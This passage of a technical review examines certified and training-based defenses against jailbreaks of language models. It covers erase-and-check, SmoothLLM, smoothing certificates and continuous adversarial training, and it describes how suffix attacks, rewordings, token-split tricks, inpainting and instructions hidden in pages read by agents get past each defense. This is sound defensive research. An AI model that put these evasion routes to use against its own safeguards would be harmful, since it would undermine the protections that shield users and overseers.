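With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94, so a defender who ignores the oracle's errors and uses 0.90 has a conservative estimate of p. The estimate is conservative whenever q is above one half and ε is below it. The formula assumes that the oracle errs equally often in both directions, which may not hold for answers that an attacker has influenced. The method covers only changes to an image that accompanies the prompt, and changes to the text are left for future work.

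For text, the masking bound makes the model's own answer hard to protect. To keep a majority of answers safe after one changed token, the defender has to mask more than half of the prompt, and few models can answer a question with half its words missing. A filter in front of the model has an easier task, because it only has to recognise a harmful request and can reject a prompt if a few of its masked copies look suspicious. Most of the guarantees below therefore concern filters.

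### Erasing tokens until the request reappears

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. To defend against an adversarial suffix of up to d tokens, the program runs a harmfulness filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

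Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker appends 15 tokens to it. With d = 20, one of the versions is missing exactly those 15 tokens, so it is P itself, and the program rejects the prompt whichever tokens the attacker chose. The program therefore certifiably catches at least the share of harmful requests that the filter catches without any attack, and measuring that share doesn't require generating attacks.

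An attacker can also insert a block of tokens in the middle of the request or scatter single tokens through it. The same argument works if the program erases every possible block, or every possible subset, of up to d tokens. The number of checks grows very differently in the three cases, as a 40-token prompt shows:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks for up to 6 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
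|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | 619 billion |

For k separate blocks in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)^k.

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. One uses the chatbot Llama 2 to judge whether a text is harmful, and it caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection. The other is DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, and it caught all 120 AdvBench requests reserved for testing. They used the other 400 to train and tune it, so the 100% may not extend to other kinds of requests. Both percentages apply to every kind of insertion and every d, provided the program runs all the checks.

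Each additional check makes the program more likely to reject a harmless prompt, because any check can raise a false alarm. Erasing one word can turn a question about preventing a crime into a question about committing it. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 611 checks would reject 46%. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. With DistilBERT as the filter, the program accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts when it erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, and took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. With Llama 2, it became too slow and too inaccurate for blocks longer than 12 tokens. Covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with DistilBERT.

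Faster variants of the program lose the guarantee, but one that checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught over 90% of prompts with suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search program, in under 0.03 seconds. Without erasing, the same filter missed every harmful request with a 20-token suffix, so nearly all of the detection depends on the erasing.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, erasing tokens cannot restore the original, and the program catches the prompt only if the filter happens to flag what is left. There is also no protection against a harmful request that the filter misses even without added tokens.

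### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 to protect the model's own answer. It makes several copies of a prompt, replaces a share of the characters in each with random ones, and has the model answer every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the user receives an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

The guarantee assumes that adversarial suffixes are fragile. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) restates this assumption by calling a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. For such a suffix, the defender can calculate how often random changes hit at least k characters, and from that how often the majority is safe. But the certificates described so far cover every input in a set, while this one covers only suffixes that satisfy the assumption,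 which nobody can check for a suffix that doesn't exist yet.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found it too strict. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell steeply but never reached zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, a curve fitted to the results was

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

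which gives 4.4% at six changed characters. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak with at least k changed characters in its suffix succeeds with probability at most ε. Let H be the number of random changes that land in the suffix. Each copy is then safe with probability at least α, where

$$\alpha = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(H \ge k), \qquad P(H = h) = \frac{\binom{s}{h}\binom{r}{c-h}}{\binom{s+r}{c}}$$

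Here s is the number of characters in the suffix, r the number in the rest of the prompt, and c the number the program changes. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the program changes 24. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the changes hit the suffix often enough in 97.8% of copies, so α is about 0.93. A majority vote over ten copies would then fail about twice in 100,000 attacks.

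That last step is doubtful, because the 5% is an average over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives almost any six changes and the others never do. The average is still 5%, but voting doesn't help against the suffixes that survive, so the defense fails against about 5% of suffixes however many copies it uses. An attacker would look for those suffixes. The threat model partly excludes this, since the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the altered copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also warn that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They found that PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, requires a larger k.

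The result helps predict how well SmoothLLM will do against attacks like those already measured, but it does not prove that every suffix will fail. Running the model ten times per prompt takes a modest amount of computation.

### Two changed tokens

Chen and colleagues certify a filter and need no assumption about the attack. Their perturbation set contains every prompt that differs from the original in up to d tokens. The program masks 10% of the tokens or replaces them at random, uses a second model to repair the text, and runs the filter on the result. The table gives average radii on AdvBench. The last column uses SmoothLLM's noise, which alters characters, so its radii are in characters.

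| Model used as filter | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Ceiling set by human judgement | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The largest radius for these filters is 2.02 tokens, for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Random replacement has a slightly better bound, but it lowered the radius for both Llama models, presumably because it led them to make more errors.

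Such light noise can certify anything only because the filter rejects a prompt when as few as 0.0046% of its noisy copies look harmful. Under the masking bound, certifying a harmful prompt against one changed token requires just over 90% of the original's copies to look harmful. The requirement rises to 99% for two tokens, 99.9% for three and 99.995% for four. Certifying against five is impossible at this noise level, even if every copy looks harmful.

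The low threshold also means the filter needs a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies per prompt to certify the model, and they say that users need only a constant number of runs after developers have done this. But so few of an attacked prompt's copies are guaranteed to look harmful that a filter checking 100 copies is guaranteed only a 0.5% chance of catching the attack. It would need about 100,000 copies to guarantee a 99% chance. Elsewhere, they concede that the large number of copies limits practical use.

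In their abstract, they also report that GPT-4o withstands an average of 6.41 added suffix tokens. The paper's results list this figure twice, both times for Llama-3-8B, so it almost certainly belongs to that model. In the suffix test, the program adds noise only after a fixed opening part of the prompt. The average radius was 3.72 with 10% of those later tokens replaced, 6.41 with 25%, and 11.47 with 50%. Replacing all of them amounts to erasing the suffix, so the filter can use only the opening part and the radius is unlimited. A radius of 6.41 covers about a third of the usual 20-token suffix, so erase-and-check gives the stronger guarantee here. It also needs far fewer runs.

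### Why three tokens would usually be too many

Replacing the name of the weapon with "cake" can turn a request for instructions to build a weapon into a request for a recipe. A filter with a certified radius of one token at the original request would have to reject the recipe request too. Chen and colleagues define the number of key words K as the smallest number of changes that makes a request harmless. No correct filter can have a radius above K − 1. On AdvBench, this limit averages 2.12, so requests have about three key words on average.

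The noise leads to the same limit. If a request has three key words, a program that masks 10% of the tokens hides all three in one copy out of 1,000. The filter can't flag that copy without also flagging harmless prompts, so it flags at most 99.9% of the copies. That is enough to certify two tokens, but three require slightly more.

Llama-3-8B reached an average radius of 2.76, above the ceiling, when GPT-4o filled in the masked words. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o uses grammar to guess the missing words, whereas their count of key words allows ungrammatical replacements. If so, the extra radius comes from rejecting harmless but ungrammatical sentences, which does little harm unless users write that way.

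For short requests, the certified radius is already 2.02 token changes out of a possible 2.12, so better mathematics can add almost nothing. The limit comes from measuring distance by the number of changed tokens. Three changes are usually enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, while a rewording of the harmful request may be 15 changes away. A radius large enough to include that rewording would also include the harmless request.

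Noise becomes the limiting factor for longer prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within one prompt, so an attacker has to change the key words in every repetition to make the prompt harmless. The filter is Llama-3-8B.

| Times each request appears | Ceiling | Radius, 10% masked | Radius, 25% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
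| 3 | 8.36 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 3.88 | 6.84 |

With 10% masking, the threshold limits the radius to just below four. Heavier masking raises that limit but more often hides the key words of short requests.

### Newer methods and their proofs

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) reports much larger radii for a defence that protects the model's own decision to refuse. Developers first fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments. The defence then divides each prompt into a fixed template, which the attacker can't edit, and the user's text. It hides a random part of the user's text by blocking the model's attention to those tokens, which leaves the positions of the others unchanged. With 70% of the tokens visible, the paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

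The proof does not support this figure. As with CERT-ED, the proof requires the top answer's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that all changed tokens are hidden. The theorem and the program instead use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by one. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. Since a lead cannot exceed 1, the correct radius is zero. Even the printed formula allows at most about seven tokens with the 100,000 copies used, and another table in the paper gives a median of eight for the same setting.

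With only 10% of the tokens visible, the correct condition could certify at most six changes, but the paper reports a median of 28. The model's score on a general knowledge test also falls to 34.2% at that setting, half its usual level. The fine-tuning may still be a good defense in practice, since GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of the tokens visible. The certification runs took about 450 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

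*CluCERT* certifies a model's answers to classification and maths questions in its main experiments. It masks words, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, it reports these average radii in words, counted after its filter has shortened the text:

| Task | Masking alone | Self-denoising | CluCERT without grouping | CluCERT |
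|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| News topics | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

In the self-denoising method, from *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), the language model itself fills in the masked words, and the attacker may replace a word with any other word, not just a synonym. *CluCERT* also states its guarantee for arbitrary replacements, and it is about 6.8 times as fast because it looks up synonyms instead of using the model to fill in words.

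But that shortcut breaks the proof, which requires the original and attacked texts to become identical once the noise has masked all the changed words. If the program fills a gap with a synonym of the masked word, the two texts receive different fillings and remain different, so the attacker's choice of word still influences the result. The grouping step causes a similar problem, because an attack could change which group is largest, and the theorem about grouping only assumes that grouping raises the right answer's share. The bound also includes a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the damage an attack can do. Any value below 1 needs its own proof, or the radius is only an estimate.

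*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* describes DCRS, a 2026 method for models that generate text. According to the paper, a token count treats every replacement as equally serious. DCRS selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, so its perturbation set limits both the number of changed tokens and the distance their embeddings move. To handle suffixes, it fills the end of the prompt with dummy tokens, which an attack then replaces instead of lengthening the prompt. This requires a fixed maximum suffix length.

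The finer measure could help against attacks that swap a word for a close neighbour. However, a short distance doesn't guarantee a small change of meaning, as in the earlier example of "good" and "bad". An attacker who appends nonsense also has no reason to stay close to the dummy tokens. If all embeddings were equally far apart, as in the idealised example with Gaussian noise, the distance would add no information to the count.

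### Characters, tokens and unusual splits

GPT-4o's radii of 2.02 tokens and 3.84 characters come from the same test, but the larger number is not a stronger guarantee because the units differ. Replacing "approved" with "prohibited" may change only one token but changes more than four characters, while four typos can affect a dozen tokens. Neither guarantee therefore implies the other, and two radii can't be compared unless their units are given.

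Tokens are also an unstable unit, because the same text can be split in many ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution". If a small vocabulary contains the whole word, the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and every single letter, the word can be split in nine ways, using one to ten tokens. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. A tokenizer normally picks the same split every time, called the canonical one, and most models are trained only on that split.

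When Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters random splits instead, its accuracy on word puzzles, such as counting letters, fell by 29.8%. The split matters more than usual in these puzzles. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 percentage points on the puzzles and between 1.2 and 5.2 on six ordinary benchmarks. Fine-tuning on random splits made the smaller model much more stable, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. Steger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Geh and colleagues, who searched for splits that defeat a model's safety training without changing any characters in the request.

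Two identical texts can therefore be far apart by a certificate's measure of distance. Changing "revolution" from one token to ten single-letter tokens takes ten edits, which is outside every radius in this section except those for long suffixes, which don't cover changes to the request itself. A chat service splits the text itself, so only someone who runs the model or sends it token numbers can choose the split directly.

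Ordinary typing can invalidate a guarantee that counts tokens. Erase-and-check assumes that the tokens of the original request remain after the attack. If the request ends in "plan" and the attacker types "ts" directly after it, the tokenizer may produce the single token "plants", and erasing whole tokens cannot recover "plan". Kumar and colleagues handle the opposite case, in which an insertion splits a token, by converting the pieces back to text before passing them to the filter. Erasing characters instead of tokens would fix both cases but require more checks.

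### Rewritten requests, conversations and documents

A certificate that covers changes to a few tokens is of little use against a reworded request. If an attacker completely rewrites a 20-token request, nearly every token changes, far more than a radius of two covers. Erase-and-check doesn't help either, because the original wording is no longer in the prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover long hand-written jailbreaks or any insertion or deletion. In one of their tests, noise made Vicuna more vulnerable to a long prompt full of examples, possibly because the repair step rephrased the request more discreetly.

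In a long conversation, each message can be harmless on its own even as the conversation gradually leads the model to a harmful answer. Kumarappan and Mehrotra treat this as a separate threat and cite a finding that manipulation over several turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. The certificates above start from one harmful prompt and limit how far an attacker can alter it, but a conversation like this may not contain a harmful prompt.

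Documents cause a different problem for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Erase-and-check's guarantee for inserted blocks does not apply to this attack, because it assumes that the text is harmful without the block. Here the page and the user's request are harmless, and the harm comes from the block. Erase-and-check would also need about 645,000 checks for a 300-token paragraph hidden in a 2,000-token page. The filter might flag the block when it reads the page, but no theorem guarantees this.

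Defenders of certificates can reply that a guarantee against a stated set of attacks is better than no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues point out that newer attacks keep defeating defenses without guarantees. For example, some developers tried to reject prompts that looked like gibberish, and attackers then found suffixes that read naturally. A guarantee against every suffix of up to 20 tokens covers both kinds, including suffixes found by future search programs. Stating the set also lets critics identify attacks outside it, such as the hidden paragraph.

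The reply is convincing for suffixes, where running a small filter 21 times stops a whole class of automated attacks that had completely defeated the same filter. It is much weaker for two replaced tokens, because an attacker loses little by changing a third token or rewriting the sentence. Chen and colleagues offer their bounds as a way to measure the worst case, and say that safety training and carefully worded system prompts may be far more practical defenses.

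## Training language models against embedding perturbations

Certificates for prompts cover a fixed number of edits. Adversarial training offers no proof, but it changes how the model itself answers and may help against attacks that nobody listed in advance. It is hard to apply to language models because it needs a steady supply of new attacks, and searching for harmful token sequences is slow. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues avoided that search by shifting the embeddings of a prompt's tokens. The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type, but training on them made the models much harder to attack with typed prompts. This is the strongest evidence, ahead of the botnet result, that protection learned in a continuous space can carry over to discrete inputs.

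### One step of continuous training

Take a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ that complies with it, and a safe reply y, which in these experiments was always "Sorry, I can't do that". The program looks up the embedding of every token in the request and adds a shift to each, choosing shifts that make the harmful reply more likely. It takes ten small steps along the gradient and keeps every shift within a radius ε. The trainer then adjusts the model to lower the loss

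$$-\log p\big(y \mid E(x)+\delta\big) \;+\; \log p\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big) \;-\; \log p\big(y_u \mid x_u\big)$$

where E(x) stands for the embeddings and δ for the shifts. The first term falls when the model refuses despite the shifts, and the second when the harmful reply becomes less likely. The third term uses ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) to keep the model from refusing everything.

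The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by another 6.9. In early trials this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues limited how much it could lower the loss. They call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). A variant, CAPO, compares the probabilities of the two replies with those under the original model and does not need ordinary conversations as training data.

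The paper gives radii of 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length, although its appendix lists 30% for two of the CAT models. In the idealised vocabulary used earlier, swapping a token moves the input 14 to 28 times the 5 to 10% radius, so the ball contains no other prompt. An adversarial suffix also lies outside the ball, because it adds tokens, which the training never does.

Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT and CAPO with R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the model to generate one attack, while CAT needed 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. The difference in computing time is probably smaller, since *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 processor-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

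### Attack success before and after

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five small open models with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. They used GCG, the rewriting attack PAIR, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded, before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
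|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GCG's success rate drops sharply for every model, even though the training included no suffixes. The embedding shifts were essential to this drop. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini on the same kind of data without the shifts, the rate changed by at most 2.5 points. Training Gemma using CAPO with one search step instead of ten still lowered the rate by 62.5 points.

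These results are measurements, not certificates, because no proven bound covers the perturbations inside the ball, let alone the prompts outside it. With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points to the measured success rate, and even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% for that attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the radius, embedding attacks broke every trained model.

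The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are best treated as historical. Even for these models, the results depend heavily on the choice of test. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 60% after R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of both models and measured 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking.

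The training also made the models less useful. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell by less than four points, but Zephyr's score for conversation quality fell from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10. Phi-3-mini answered only 65% of 40 plainly harmless requests, down from 97.5%. The Zephyr model trained with R2D2 answered even fewer, at 42.5%.

### Prompts that the training had missed

Dékány and colleagues counted a request as broken if it succeeded either as written or through any of six attacks. By that measure, CAT protected few requests. Their own method, MixAT, starts half of its training batches from persuasive rewordings of the request and adds embedding shifts. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of 40 requests broken, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmless requests answered in XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

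| Model | No defense | CAT | Rewordings without shifts | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100; 98.8 | 67.5; 50.0 | 77.5; 94.0 | 15.0; 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0; 98.0 | 82.5; 48.4 | 70.0; 84.4 | 25.0; 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100; 99.2 | 92.5; 52.4 | 85.0; 71.6 | 15.0; 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100; 98.8 | 82.5; 42.0 | 100; 92.0 | 7.5; 47.2 |

Neither rewordings nor shifts work well alone. GCG's success rates were between 52.5% and 80% against models trained on rewordings without shifts, but between 5% and 22.5% against MixAT models, so the shifts add protection against suffixes. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered the share of broken requests further, to between 5% and 15% on three models, but on Zephyr it raised the cost from about $11 to $80. MixAT models also refuse many harmless requests, and three of the four answer fewer than half.

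Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute the remaining failures to the small set of requests used in training. CAT searches for the worst shift around each request, but misses natural rewordings farther away, such as the same question in the past tense. To find such prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. They gave the model a harmful reply and had it generate prompts that could have preceded that reply. From 1,000 prompts per request, they kept the 16 that worked best. The same technique can be used as an attack, called inpainting.

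Their tests on Llama 3 8B used 100 harmful requests and clearly separate the effects of the two ingredients. The Best-of-N attack tries many random alterations of a prompt. The figures are percentages.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Generated prompts without shifts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
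| Generated prompts with shifts | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |

Embedding shifts stopped Best-of-N and did little against inpainting, while the generated prompts did the opposite. The combination left 36% of requests open to at least one attack on Llama 3, and 18% on Qwen 2.5 14B, where CAT left 93%. The inpainting test favours the combined method, however, because the same technique wrote its training prompts. (Undefended Llama 3 answers 98% of XSTest in one paper and 66% in the other, so the two sets of refusal figures aren't comparable.)

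### Harder examples and other kinds of attack

Adversarial training normally averages the loss over all examples, so a few requests that remain easy to attack count for little. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average of the losses Lᵢ with

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

plus a term that helps to set τ during training. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. In a plain average, the hard example has a quarter of the influence on the model. With τ = 10 it has a third, and with τ = 1 it has 95%.

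On Mistral, reweighting roughly halved the average attack success rate, from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. On other models, some of the gains came with many more refusals. On Zephyr, the success rate for CAPO fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version reduced the success rate for CAT to zero but answered only 65% of harmless requests. The four tests were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not include PAIR and inpainting, which had done the most damage to CAT, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting offers no guarantee against very different attacks.

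Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods, including the one by Hu and colleagues, also provoke a narrow range of behaviour, because each search pushes the model towards one fixed harmful reply or removes one internal signal for refusing. Their method learns several shifts in an early layer that change the later layers in different directions, then trains the model to refuse under all of them. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

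Training on embedding shifts does not always give the best results. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in pages that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 2.2 to 7.0% of the time after six versions of embedding training, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The differences are small, but they gave no reason to prefer embeddings, and the team trained on text.

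An attacker model tried 240 injections per training example against an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the best ones were used to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a new loss. An attacker with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded against the trained model on 8.8% of 80 test cases, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defense trained on simple fixed injections. The new model also did ordinary tasks slightly better than the one with the earlier defense. Training on strong text attacks had evidently become practical for this problem, which weakens the original argument for embedding shifts.

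### A theorem about linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain why training against embedding shifts helps defend against adversarial prompts. They study a linear transformer, a simplified model that lacks the usual nonlinear steps. Its input is N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a query x_q whose label the model has to predict. An embedding matrix W multiplies every x. During training, an attacker shifts each embedded example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding.

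Fu and Wang replace the training loss with a larger expression that they can minimise exactly. They then prove that the resulting model's expected error under attack is at most

$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why continuous training protects against jailbreak prompts.

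The theorem covers only inputs that are vectors of real numbers drawn from a normal distribution. At test time, the attacker may shift these inputs by any amount up to ρ, however small. Because the embedding is linear, this moves the embedded input by at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the embedding's largest singular value. The test attack is therefore the same kind of perturbation as the training attack, and the proof does not show that robustness to continuous perturbations carries over to discrete inputs.

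Fu and Wang point out that a token can also be written as a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and that a language model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix. The algebra matches, but these vectors aren't normally distributed, and changing one token to another moves the vector a distance of √2, with no valid tokens in between.

The bound also permits an unwelcome kind of robustness. Take one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, an embedding that leaves them unchanged, and a very large number of examples. Without an attack, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction reduces to

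$$\hat y = \frac{w\,x_q}{1+\epsilon^2}$$

The prediction is correct at ε = 0, half the correct value at ε = 1, and a tenth of it at ε = 3. The attacker's influence through the examples shrinks by the same factor. As the radius grows, the model approaches one that always predicts zero, which no attack can change. The constant O(1) term in the bound allows for the error of such a model. If training enlarged the embedding along with the radius, the prediction would shrink less, but the first term of the bound would not necessarily fall.

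Fu and Wang infer from the bound that W should have neither very large nor very small singular values, and they add to CAT a penalty on the variance of these values. They tested this version on six models with 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. Each cell in the table gives the figures for the original model, CAT, and CAT with the penalty. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

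| Model | GCG success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6; 12.6; 16.4 | 76.9; 36.7; 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6; 7.4; 7.6 | 91.0; 15.8; 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0; 23.6; 15.6 | 86.7; 67.5; 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2; 3.4; 2.4 | 86.0; 45.7; 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2; 20.6; 16.8 | 91.1; 77.1; 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8; 18.0; 16.0 | 64.0; 41.8; 40.4 |

CAT again cut GCG's success rate on every model but made some much less useful. With the penalty added, the win rate nearly doubled on Vicuna and Mistral but fell by a third on Llama 3.1. The improvements are hard to attribute to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added it, and that change alone could leave a model more useful. When they varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0, the results showed no clear trend.

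### Why the protection might transfer

Training may make the model's behaviour smoother around harmful requests, so that it treats a request with a suffix much like the same request without one. This would explain why fine-tuning without shifts gave no protection, and why shifts helped against GCG and Best-of-N where training on other prompts did not. It would also explain why inpainting still works, since its prompts can be far from any request in the training data. But smoothness within 5% of an embedding's length doesn't imply smoothness when a whole token changes. The radius may not matter much, because Hu and colleagues set none, limited only the number of search steps, and still got strong protection against GCG.

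A general habit of refusing would also lower every attack success rate, and the models acquired some of this habit, since they refused harmless requests. The habit can depend on phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that polite phrasing also got it to give bomb-making instructions. They saw the same tendency in their own models, though politely worded harmful requests succeeded less often after CAT, with the rate on Mistral falling from 42.5% to 15%.

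Refusing more often can't fully explain the drop in attack success. After CAT, Gemma answered all 40 harmless requests, while GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5%. Llama 3 refused more than half of the XSTest prompts, yet 88% of the inpainting attacks still succeeded against it.

The attacks may also have been too weak to expose the gap between embeddings and text. Later attacks succeeded on most of the requests that CAT had seemed to block. Weak attacks alone don't explain why the same search succeeds less often after training, but the training may have made harmful prompts harder to find without making them much rarer. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma.

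The evidence best fits a combination of two effects. Training on embedding perturbations seems to give real protection near the training requests, and more frequent refusals account for some of the remaining improvement. Reworded requests mostly still work despite both.

An exhaustive test would show how much the weakness of GCG's search matters. For a small model, a researcher could compute the probability of the harmful reply, before and after training, for every prompt made by appending or replacing one token. If the number of prompts likely to produce that reply fell about as much as GCG's success rate, the protection would be real for one-token changes.

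Researchers can control for a model's general tendency to refuse by comparing models that answer the same share of harmless requests. Hu and colleagues did this to test their choice of training prompts. At equal compliance, the model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per request resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, while the one trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%. Comparing models trained with and without embedding perturbations in the same way would test the effect of the perturbations. Researchers could also add GCG-style suffixes to harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, to check whether a model has learned to refuse odd text.

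If smoothness explains the protection, then at a fixed rate of refusing harmless requests, protection should grow with the training radius and shrink as prompts get further from the training requests. Training on random shifts should protect less than training on shifts of the same length chosen by an attacker, because random shifts rarely point in the directions where the model is weakest.

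## What a failed attack on a language model shows

The drop in GCG's success rate after training on embedding shifts could mean that few working suffixes remained or that the search had become worse at finding them. A failed attack on an image model is less ambiguous. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple gradient searches reliably break image defenses, while gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

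### Small steps and jumps

A gradient describes what happens when the input changes by a tiny amount. Consider an invented model in which each token's embedding is a single number e, and an attack succeeds if the score

$$s(e) = 2e + 2e^2 - 4e^3$$

is above 1. The current token is at e = 0, where the score is 0 and the slope is 2. For a step of 0.03, about the usual limit for a pixel, the slope predicts a gain of 0.060, and the true gain is 0.062. An image attack recalculates the slope after each such step.

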